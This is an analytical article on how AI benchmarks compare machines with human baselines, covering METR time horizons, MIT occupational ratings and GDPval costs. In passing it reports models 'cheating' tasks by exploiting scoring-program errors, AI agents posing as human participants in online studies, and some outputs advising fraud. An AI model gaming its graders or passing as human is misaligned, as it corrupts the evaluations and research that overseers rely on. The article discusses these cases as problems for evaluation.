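| Invoice checks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Records of customer calls | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Checks for policy violations | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Slides | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Airline bookings | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Questions about customer data | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Banking support | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The agent beats the weaker person on four tasks, the average on three and the stronger person on one. Whether it is "human-level on most tasks" depends on which of these human scores it is compared with. Two people per task are also too few to tell whether small differences are real. On the questions about customer data, Srivastava and colleagues report a score of 0.65 ± 0.12 for the agent, so its lead of 0.05 over the average may be due to chance.

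The machine's score needs the same scrutiny. Srivastava and colleagues averaged three successful builds by the agent but counted every human attempt, which favours the agent if any of its builds failed. Their main ranking of models used a much harsher measure, the lowest score each test item received across three builds, to reward models that work reliably. A model that passes each item 60% of the time would get about 22% on that measure (0.6³), so comparing it with a person's average would be misleading.

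Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model's average over six runs with the best human attempt, which favoured people. Even so, the strongest model, Opus 5.5, reached comparable scores with 2.3 times less computing time than the experts needed on the seven tasks it did not refuse.

### How many people are enough?

Suppose 20 people take a test and average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points (roughly the typical distance of a person's score from the average). The 95% confidence interval for the average is:

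mean ± t × s/√n

Here s is the standard deviation, n is the number of people and t is about 2. With 20 people, the interval runs from 55.3% to 64.7%. With 200 people and the same spread, it runs from 58.6% to 61.4%. A machine that scores 63% is clearly better than the average person based on the larger sample, but might not be based on the smaller one.

The machine is only slightly better than the average person. If people's scores follow a bell curve, a score of 63% beats about 62% of people. A large sample can make a small lead statistically certain without making it important, so researchers should report where the machine falls among people as well as whether it beats their average.

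Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CogArena*, do this for AI agents in online psychology experiments. They score each measure of accuracy as Φ((x − μ)/σ), where x is the agent's result and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the human participants. Φ gives the share of a bell curve below that point. An agent that matches the average participant scores 0.5, and the machine in the example above would score Φ(0.3), or 0.62. They leave out measures on which a higher value isn't better, such as moral preferences.

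Adding participants makes the average more certain but also raises the best score. With the spread assumed above, the best of 20 people would score about 79%, and the best of 200 from the same population about 87%. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the best person in their sample, but note that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to quantify. Their most demanding standard uses the 99th percentile instead.

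The same difficulty affects the expert baseline in TasteVal, which averaged three experts per task. The 95% interval for the best model's advantage is 1.15 to 4.37, and Jaffe and Sherburn say that differences between tasks account for most of the uncertainty. A fourth expert on each task could only have raised the baseline or left it unchanged.

A large human sample can't make up for a short test. If we treat the test items as a sample of the tasks that matter, a machine that gets 63 of 100 right has a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 72%. Comparing people and machines item by item reduces this problem, because both face the same easy and hard items. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

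Some questions have no right answer, such as who is most to blame when several people contributed to an accident. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, compared 50 models with human participants on 258 commonsense reasoning experiments, many of which ask questions of this kind. They also split the participants into two halves and compared the halves' average answers. For text experiments, the squared correlation was 0.93 between the two halves and 0.59 between the best model and people. Without the comparison between halves, a reader couldn't tell whether the model had fallen short or people disagree too much for their answers to be predictable.

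### Finding participants and paying them

Cost helps explain why expert samples are small. An expert's attempt in TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, including pay at $119 an hour, computing time and the AI system that wrote the code. If each of the 24 experts made one attempt, the baseline cost about $220,000. Testing 200 experts at that rate would cost about $1.8 million.

Crowdsourcing sites are much cheaper, but researchers can no longer be sure that their participants are people. Fernandez and colleagues warn that an AI agent can sign up for an online study, pass its attention checks and submit plausible answers, and that current methods don't catch it. Careless participants lower a human baseline, but an undetected AI agent could raise or lower it, and researchers would then be comparing a machine with a mixture of people and machines.

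Fernandez and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by calculating their baselines from results that earlier researchers had released, where such data existed. This costs little, and data collected before capable agents existed can't contain agents' answers. But the participants came from different groups, recruited in different years for different purposes, and they took the original experiments rather than the versions Fernandez and colleagues adapted. A score of 0.5 may therefore represent a different kind of average person from one experiment to another.

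Replication can show whether old data are still usable. Wu and colleagues reran 15 of their experiments with new participants and compared the answers with the original ones. Their system can rerun any experiment this way, and they exclude those they find unreliable.

Pay also has to motivate effort, because participants who earn the same however well they perform may rush, as some players of the online guessing games may have done. Paying for accuracy helps, but only if participants understand the scoring. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to strengthen their baseline by paying each expert to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short review of it before starting.

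### Which items, and with what help?

People and machines should answer the same items, or random selections from the same pool. If researchers save money by giving people only the short items, the human average will probably be too high, because short items tend to be easier.

Giving people and machines the same items doesn't ensure a fair comparison if the items were designed for people. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that people can work with by hand, so a model's score won't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Burnell and colleagues recommend tests with items of varied difficulty and format, because the quirks of one format can raise or lower scores for people and machines alike.

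The tools that participants are allowed to use can change what a human baseline measures. In the software-building test, people could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, running on Opus 4.8, the same model the agent used. The human scores are therefore for a person working with Opus 4.8, and the gap between the human and agent scores is closer to a measure of what the person adds. Part of that added value seems to come from asking questions. People drew out 83% of the requirements that a simulated client would reveal only when asked, while the best model drew out 65% and Opus 4.8 drew out 59%.

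Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work differently. Experts had to design experiments and interpret the results without AI, but an AI system wrote and ran the code for both experts and models, without being told which it was working for. This isolates the skill they wanted to measure, since programming slowly doesn't put a good researcher at a disadvantage. It also means the results describe only part of a researcher's job.

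Allowing and forbidding AI assistance in a human baseline are both defensible. A baseline without assistance is easier to compare from year to year, but many professionals no longer work that way. A baseline that allows any current assistant reflects present practice but may rise with every new model, so a machine could improve for years without overtaking people because they would be using it too.

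Time limits can also help or hinder performance. Srivastava and colleagues gave people a flexible limit of four hours, while their own agent had three hours for each build. Jaffe and Sherburn gave everyone 40 hours on the same type of processor within a total of 120 hours. Researchers can also use the time people take as a separate measure of performance.

### A scale for the whole of humanity

If each benchmark has its own group of people, "human level" on one can't be compared with "human level" on another. Romero and colleagues propose a common scale based on everyone alive. An item's level would be:

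L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would answer the item correctly, and B is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and one that one in a hundred can solve is at level 2. Anyone could then interpret the profile of a machine that solves level 2 items in reasoning but only level 1 items in social understanding.

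Nobody can test a random sample of humanity on every item, so Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate how the whole world would do. They started with results from existing tests, including two international school assessments and a British health study. For each item, they gave a language model the item itself, a description of the people who took it and their success rate. The estimates allowed for differences in age, schooling and language, and for what adults forget after leaving school.

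To check the method, the researchers hid a test's overall results and had language models predict them from the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points for the subgroup's unadjusted success rates.

The adjustments seem to have made predictions less accurate on TIMSS, an assessment of schoolchildren in many countries. The adjusted predictions were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup results. Romero and colleagues attribute the weaker performance to the test's more varied content and to differences between countries, which an estimate for the whole world has to get right. They expect better models to improve performance.

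Even these checks were easier than estimating how all of humanity would perform, because each subgroup was part of the total that the language models had to predict, and its members had taken the same test in the same study. No results exist for all of humanity, so no one can check the final estimates against them.

The levels also don't yet mean the same thing for different abilities. A language model first rated how demanding each item was on a written scale from 0 to 5, and Romero and colleagues then calculated the base that best fitted the estimated success rates for each ability. The base was about 5 for knowledge and 17 for attention. By these estimates, about one person in 130 could answer a level 3 knowledge item, but only one in 4,900 could answer a level 3 attention item. For comprehension the base was close to 1, so the ratings barely predicted how many people would succeed.

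A corrected scale could help researchers compare results across old benchmarks without testing more people. It would help less with questions about automation, because employers compare a machine with the workers they could hire rather than with a random person.

### Are identical conditions fair?

Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. A difference in any of these could also explain a gap in scores. If people look at a picture while a model reads a description of it, the model might score low because the description is poor. Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by generating the participants' web page and the model's prompt from a single specification.

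Fernandez and colleagues go further and make AI agents use the same kind of web pages as people, with the same deadlines. They illustrate the reason with the Stroop task, in which a participant sees the word "red" in blue ink and must name the ink colour. The task tests attention and the ability to suppress a habit when it appears on a screen with a two-second deadline, but a written description of it mainly tests whether a model understands the instructions.

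Critics can object that identical conditions may demand different things of people and machines. An agent that operates a web page through separate software could miss a two-second deadline because of a slow connection rather than poor attention. Burnell and colleagues note that response speed depends partly on hardware and networks. In the word-guessing games, people and models saw text cut into the same tokens, but only the models had been trained on text in that form.

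Giving people and models the same amount of time doesn't make the comparison equal, because a model can read and write far more in an hour than a person can. Jaffe and Sherburn set no limit on how much text their models could generate within the 120 hours. Costs also differed. An average run of the best model cost $282, so one expert's attempt cost as much as 32 runs. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that models could do significantly better if as much money were spent on them as on the experts.

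No single rule makes a test of memory fair to both people and machines. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of historical knowledge. If the machine can search the internet, the test no longer measures its memory. Banning search for everyone fixes this, but the model has still been trained on more history books than a person could read in a lifetime. If everyone can search, the test measures how well they search. Burnell and colleagues conclude that researchers have to consider each test separately, and that people should at least have the same tools as the machine.

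Unequal conditions can make a comparison fairer. In TasteVal, experts got up to 16 hours of paid reading time that did not count toward the time limit. The models had probably been trained on much of the relevant literature, and the reading time gave people a chance to catch up. Jaffe and Sherburn also wrote new tasks and keep them secret, so that no model can have been trained on the solutions.

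The right conditions depend on what the researchers want to claim. If they want to know whether a model has a particular ability, such as memory or attention, they should test people and the model under conditions as similar as possible and check whether speed or the interface explains any difference in scores. If they want to know whether an employer could hand over a task, people and machines should each work as they would in practice, and the researchers should report the cost of both. In that case, it is fair to use a model trained on every contract law textbook, because it will still have that advantage when a client sends it a contract, but not one trained on the test contracts and their answers, because the client's contract will be new.

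## Can human working time serve as a common scale?

Scores of 60% on a translation test and 60% on a programming test have no common unit. Hours of skilled work might provide one, since almost every task takes a competent person some measurable time and employers already pay by the hour. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures a task's difficulty by how long people need to do it, and a model's ability by the task length at which it fails half the time. Researchers at MIT have used the same scale for written tasks from nearly every occupation and got a very different curve.

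### From human times to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on 66 short tasks written for the purpose and on two existing collections, HCAST (mostly software tasks) and RE-Bench (machine learning research). The tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Each model attempts every task several times, and a program scores the results.

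For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β log₁₀(T / H)

T is the human time for the task, p is the model's chance of success, and β is the slope, which is negative because models fail more often on longer tasks. H is the 50% time horizon. When T equals H, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%.

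Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes at 50% success and a slope of −2. On a 10-minute task its log odds are 2, so it succeeds 88% of the time, compared with 12% on a 1,000-minute task. An 80% chance of success corresponds to log odds of 1.39, which the model reaches on 20-minute tasks, so its horizon at 80% success is only 20 minutes.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar, because the main problem with these systems is reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results, explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. But Marcus's objection is about how useful the systems are, not how fast they improve.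 A client who can't easily check the work needs the stricter horizon, even if both grow equally fast.

At a model's 50% horizon, its success rate averages 50% across tasks, but its chance on any one task may be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks the model would reliably complete would get much more use from it than "50%" suggests.

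### The values to 2026

METR (2026) published the first five values below in January, after enlarging its set of tasks. The last value comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
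| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR corrected a mistake in its statistical fitting in March 2026, so the January values are not exactly comparable with the last one.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. To find where a curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. The chart therefore can't show how much better Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.6. Marcus replies that the tasks leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or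 95% success. He is right that a stricter horizon would fall within the range METR can measure, but it would still be weak evidence of which week-long projects a model can finish.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the enlarged set of tasks, it doubled every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Part of this speed comes from the choice of tasks, since the doubling time from 2023 was 165 days on the old set. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper without any change in the models.

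Equal ratios of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but it rose almost linearly outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to o1, whose horizon Lee puts at 40 minutes in December 2024, was within the range where difficulty hardly rose. If Fithian is right, each doubling of the horizon since then is a larger gain in ability than most of the doublings between GPT-4 and o1.

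METR has since added harder tasks, and published its new evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument presumably takes a person much less time than many of the programming tasks the same models complete, so the time a task takes people can't be the only thing that makes it hard for AI.

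Extrapolations from the chart have been both too low and too high. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that a METR researcher who made forecasts for 2026 in January found them much too conservative a month later. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. That record covers only four months at one company, and OpenAI's staff may also give models harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

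### Whose hours?

For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Suppose one of four programmers finishes a task in one hour, another finishes in four hours, and the other two give up after six. The task's length is then √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, because METR ignores the two failures. A model that completes this "2-hour task" in half its runs has succeeded as often as the professionals did. METR counts models' failures but not people's when it calculates the horizon, so a model with a 2-hour horizon isn't necessarily less reliable than a person on 2-hour tasks.

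Leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, but participants' unfamiliarity with the tasks makes them look longer. METR's participants see a task for the first time, with roughly the same instructions as the model. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and thinks its times probably overstate what an expert would need. A bug that takes a newcomer two hours to fix might take the software's maintainer 20 minutes. A model that fixes it has completed a 2-hour task on METR's scale but saves only 20 minutes of the maintainer's time.

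Human times are least certain for the longest tasks. In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks it thought would take people eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five. In the earlier set, it had measured times for six of 14 such tasks. For the others, it relied on experts' estimates or on times from quality checks. If the experts overestimated the long tasks by a factor of two, the newest models' horizons could be up to twice as long as they should be, while GPT-4's would hardly change, so part of the apparent acceleration would come from the estimates.

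In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the participants were a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR describes them as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are probably faster than the typical programmer. But if they are 30% faster on tasks of every length, all the horizons shrink by the same proportion and the doubling time stays the same. The objection is therefore stronger against the horizons themselves than against their growth, unless the bias changes with task length.

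Witkin also lists ways METR's tasks differ from real work, most of which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. The tasks require no coordination with other people, few involve scarce resources, and few penalize mistakes. METR says that, partly for these reasons, an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs.

Cheating adds another uncertainty, because a model can sometimes pass a task without doing it as intended, for example by exploiting an error in the scoring program. METR's reviewers check suspicious runs and rescore them, and their decisions can change the result a lot when there are few long tasks. Suppose a model honestly completes 30% of its runs on 16-hour tasks and cheats on another 30%. With a slope of −2, its horizon is about 6 hours if the cheating runs count as failures, 11 hours if the reviewers exclude them, and 25 hours if they count as successes. Counting them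 as failures makes sense for estimating what an employer would get, but it could understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do those tasks honestly.

### Ratings from experienced workers

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested whether success also falls steeply with task length outside software. If it does, AI progress resembles a crashing wave, because a small improvement takes models from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length. If success falls only slowly, progress resembles a rising tide, because success rates on short and long tasks improve together.

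Mertens and colleagues started from 18,786 O*NET tasks. GPT-4 picked out 11,768 on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 turned these into realistic scenarios of about 150 words and kept only those that a model could answer in text, using only the information given. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words.

The graders were US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each confirmed that a scenario was realistic, estimated how long the work would take, and rated five answers without being told that AI had written them. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible times. They ended up with 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 scenarios, which represent 6,648 tasks.

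Workers rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how a hypothetical manager would see it. Scores up to 3 mean the answer needs substantial or complete rework, and scores from 4 to 6 mean it is useful after editing. A 7 means it is usable unedited but only just sufficient, an 8 means it matches an average worker's answer, and a 9 means it is better than that. Across all models, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

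Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in duration lowered the log odds of scoring at least 7 by 0.27, which is a drop of less than 7 percentage points from a 60% success rate. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to Kwa and colleagues' data and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep.

The slope varied between groups of occupations. It was −0.39 for personal care and service and −0.28 for management, but in about half of the groups it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Average success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the scenarios covered only the written part of the job. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Models with more than 100 billion parameters did better than smaller ones, but their lead was greatest on short tasks.

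### A fast doubling time with slow gains

When the curve is flat, a small rise in success lengthens the horizon a lot. Raising success from 60% to 70% increases the log odds from 0.41 to 0.85, a gain of 0.44. With a slope of −0.27 per tenfold increase in task length, tasks must become 10^(0.44/0.27), or about 43, times longer to cancel that gain.

| | MIT ratings | METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log odds when a task takes ten times as long | −0.27 | −1.08 |
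| Success on a task ten times as long, starting from 60% | 53% | 34% |
| Growth of the horizon when success on a fixed task rises from 60% to 70% | 43-fold | 2.6-fold |

Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task the best models complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, compared with METR's 131 days, or 4.3 months. Their doubling time is short because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The log odds of success fall by 0.31 for each tenfold increase in task length, so doubling the length lowers them by 0.31 × log₁₀ 2, or 0.093. The models improve by only 0.41 a year, but that is enough to gain 0.093 in 2.7 months. If the log odds fell by 1.08 for each tenfold increase instead, the same yearly gain would give a doubling time of about nine and a half months.

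The ranking reverses if we compare success rates. On the MIT figures, the success rate on a task that models complete half the time rises by about 10 percentage points in a year. Combining METR's doubling time since 2023 with the slope of −1.08 gives a rise of about 21 points. By this measure, progress on METR's tasks is more than twice as fast, even though the doubling time is longer. Mertens and colleagues point out this problem and prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates.

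By the same calculation, success on a task of fixed length would rise from 10% to 90% in about five years on METR's figures and in nearly eleven on MIT's. The rise may be faster than METR's figures imply, because a slope fitted to many models at once, from very weak to strong, can be flatter than the curve for any one of them.

A flat curve also makes the 50% horizon nearly meaningless. The MIT equation for the best models gives a 50% horizon of about 1,300 hours, or more than seven months of full-time work, for a model released in August 2025. METR's figure for GPT-5, released that month, was 214 minutes. Hardly any of the MIT scenarios took longer than five days, so the 1,300-hour figure extrapolates far beyond the data. At 80% success, the same equation gives a horizon of less than five minutes. Comparing horizons from different studies therefore requires comparing the slopes first.

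### Why are the curves so different?

Very short tasks explain little of the difference. Some of METR's tasks take seconds and almost any model completes them, while O*NET has nothing so simple. But when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from Kwa and colleagues' data, the slope changed only from −1.08 to −0.99. The flat stretch that Fithian found doesn't explain the difference either, since it ends at 30 minutes and about 90% of the MIT ratings are for tasks that take at least that long.

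Self-reported times are a more serious possibility. METR timed people on most of its tasks, but the MIT workers only estimated how long theirs would take. Random errors in these estimates would flatten the curve by mixing short tasks with long ones. Mertens and colleagues simulated such errors and found that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27, which they consider implausible.

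Their simulation covers random errors, but the errors may be systematic. Suppose a worker says that a market report takes 20 hours, including 18 hours to find the figures. The scenario supplies the figures, so the model has to do only the remaining two hours of work. If a tenfold difference in reported time corresponded to only a 1.8-fold difference in the part left to the model, METR's slope would produce MIT's result. This is plausible because scenarios were limited to 150 words and answers to 700. The average reported time was 10.6 hours, and few people spend that long writing 700 words when they already have the information.

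Grading errors would also flatten the curve. Suppose the true success rate is 90% on short tasks and 40% on tasks ten times as long. If graders accept half of the bad answers and reject a fifth of the good ones, the measured rates would be 77% and 62%. The slope in log odds would shrink by nearly three-quarters, about as much as the difference between METR's slope and MIT's.

Nobody has measured how often the MIT graders made such mistakes. Judging by the totals, nearly every scenario had a single grader, so the ratings can't be used to check whether two workers would agree. The slope was almost identical for workers who passed every attention check and workers who failed one, so carelessness is an unlikely cause. But an attentive worker can still miss an error in a short summary of analysis that would normally take a week. Human graders aren't always lenient, though. METR found that AI agents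 did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

GPT-5's screening may have removed the long tasks that models find hardest. It kept only scenarios that didn't require opening files, running software or going back to a colleague with questions, which long projects often involve. The remaining long tasks were therefore unusually suitable for a language model. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out these parts of work, but they don't estimate how much this affects the slope.

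Mertens and colleagues think the type of task may be a more important explanation. Most of METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, have definite solutions, while a letter to a client can be acceptable in many forms. METR found similar exponential growth but different horizons in other domains, including self-driving and computer use. That work relied on less detailed data, and Mertens and colleagues note that it didn't report the shapes of the curves.

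The MIT results for computer and mathematical occupations suggest that the subject of the work is not the main cause. These occupations are the closest to METR's tasks, but their slope was only −0.29, almost the same as the average. The form of the work differs more. METR's agents take many steps, and one uncorrected mistake can make the final program fail. The MIT models write a single short answer, and a reader decides whether it is good enough. The MIT curve is therefore a better guide to whether a model can draft a memo, and METR's to whether it can carry out a long project with little help.

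### The projection for 2030

Mertens and colleagues estimate that by 2030, models will give at least minimally sufficient answers to most of the tasks in their survey 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the task's length. The range is 85% to 96% for answers as good as an average worker's and 78% to 91% for better answers than that. These figures assume that AI keeps improving at the pace of recent years. The trend the researchers extend covers little more than a year, from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025.

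They call the projection an upper bound because computing power may become too expensive to keep growing as fast, and algorithms and hardware may improve more slowly. These are good reasons to expect slower progress, but they don't rule out faster progress. Grading may also limit measured success. If workers reject one good answer in ten, measured success can't exceed 90%, however good the models become.

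Researchers can test the projection long before 2030. For the best models released in late 2026, the same equation predicts about 80% success on tasks that take people an hour and a half, up from just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. New ratings of the same scenarios would show whether the trend has continued. Better scores wouldn't show that models can do the parts of the work the scenarios leave out, though.

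### From hours to dollars

METR has also used human working time to compare costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

METR estimated how many hours of human work went into improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for every 1% gain in speed. At $150 an hour, each 1% gain costs about $2,400, which The Decoder rounds to $2,500.

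Six models then worked on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR estimates that people would improve it by about 4% for $10,000.

The comparison depends heavily on the 16-hour figure, which METR calls very uncertain. The contributors said most of their time went into ideas that didn't work. METR includes those hours here but leaves out failed attempts when it times people for its main chart. Counting only the time spent on successful ideas would make human work look much cheaper and shorten the agents' expenditure horizons.

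## How does machine work compare with professionals' work?

The workers in the MIT study rated machine answers without seeing what a professional would have produced. In two tests from autumn 2025, graders compare a machine's work with a professional's on the same task. In February 2026, the best model matched or beat professionals on 74% of the office tasks in GDPval but only 4% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review by Epoch AI.

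### Office work in blind pairs

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, September 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, the researchers picked the occupations with the largest total pay among those that work mainly on computers. An occupation qualified if tasks that GPT-4o classed as digital made up at least 60% of its O*NET tasks, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. Workers in the 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

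Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own completed work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a potential client from a price list, following international standards that the manager must look up. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks and reports its results on these. These 220 cover 208 of the 1,470 tasks (14%) that O*NET lists for the occupations.

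Another professional from the same occupation grades each task by reading the request and ranking the unlabelled versions. Each comparison takes more than an hour. At launch, each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. The grading was not perfectly blind, because some models have a recognisable style and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues score each judgement as 1 if the grader prefers the model's version, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. They measure agreement by subtracting the difference between two graders' scores from 1. By this measure, human graders agreed 71% of the time, which is less than halfway from the 50% expected if both tossed coins to perfect agreement. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with people 66% of the time. That is 16 points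 above chance instead of 21, or about a quarter less, though OpenAI describes the gap as only five points.

Disagreement between graders also limits how high a model can score. If one version is always better and graders miss this independently and equally often, each must be wrong about 18% of the time for them to agree 71% of the time. A model that did better work on every task would then score only about 82%. Scores against the human baseline may therefore stop rising well short of 100%, although Patwardhan and colleagues say the test has no upper limit because a stronger model could replace that baseline.

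Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. Patwardhan and colleagues first described this as just over half of the tasks, then corrected it to "just under half" in a later version of the paper. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If 14% of comparisons were ties, for example, a second professional as good as the first would win 43% and lose 43%, for a win-or-tie rate of 57%.

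By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had clearly passed that level, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Another version of GPT-5.2 had 50% wins and 21% ties. These are OpenAI's results for its own models, and Brand and Burnham could not find out how many people graded each task in the later evaluations. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs the public tasks and ranked Claude Opus 4.6 well above GPT-5.2. But it uses another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to compare models only with one another, so its ranking doesn't show how any of them compares with a professional.

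Work that loses a comparison may still be usable. Other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses and rated about half of them acceptable but weaker than the professional's work. In another 23% of cases, they preferred the model's version. They rated the remaining 29% or so bad or catastrophic. About 3% of the sample was catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

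### What checking does to the savings

At launch, OpenAI said the models did the tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* notes that these figures cover only the models' running time and the cost of using them. Someone also has to check the work and redo it when it isn't good enough.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculate what happens when an expert does both. An expert takes 404 minutes per task on average, which costs $361 at the median wage for the occupation. GPT-5 costs 474 times less, or about 76 cents. Checking its version takes an expert 109 minutes and costs $86. GPT-5's version is good enough 39% of the time, and otherwise the expert does the whole task. The expected cost is therefore:

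$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307

The expert could instead keep asking GPT-5 for new versions until one passes. At a 39% success rate, that takes about 2.6 attempts on average, and each attempt costs $86.76, including the check.

| How the expert uses GPT-5 | Expected cost per task | Compared with $361 for an expert alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts its work without checking | $0.76 | 474 times cheaper |
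| Checks one attempt and redoes the task if it fails | $307 | 1.18 times cheaper |
| Checks new attempts until one passes | $222 | 1.63 times cheaper |

The saving in time shrinks in the same way, from 90-fold with no checking to 1.12-fold with one checked attempt.

Using a very cheap model can also cost more than having an expert do the whole task. GPT-4o costs 5,172 times less than an expert, but its work passes only 12.5% of the time, so checking one attempt and having the expert redo the failures costs about 11% more than having the expert do the task from the start. Checking costs $86 and the expert's work costs $361, so a model has to succeed at least 24% of the time to cover the cost of checking.

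Better models can't remove the cost of checking. Even if GPT-5's work passed every time, each task would still cost about $87, so the work couldn't become much more than four times cheaper unless experts checked faster or checked only some of it.

The 1.63 figure is probably too high, because the calculation assumes the same 39% chance on every attempt at every task. If GPT-5 can never do some tasks, an expert who keeps trying them will check one failed attempt after another. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that experts would improve their instructions after a failure and check faster with practice. An expert could also repair a weak draft instead of starting again. The comparison also leaves out any review of the professional's own work, which a supervisor would often do.

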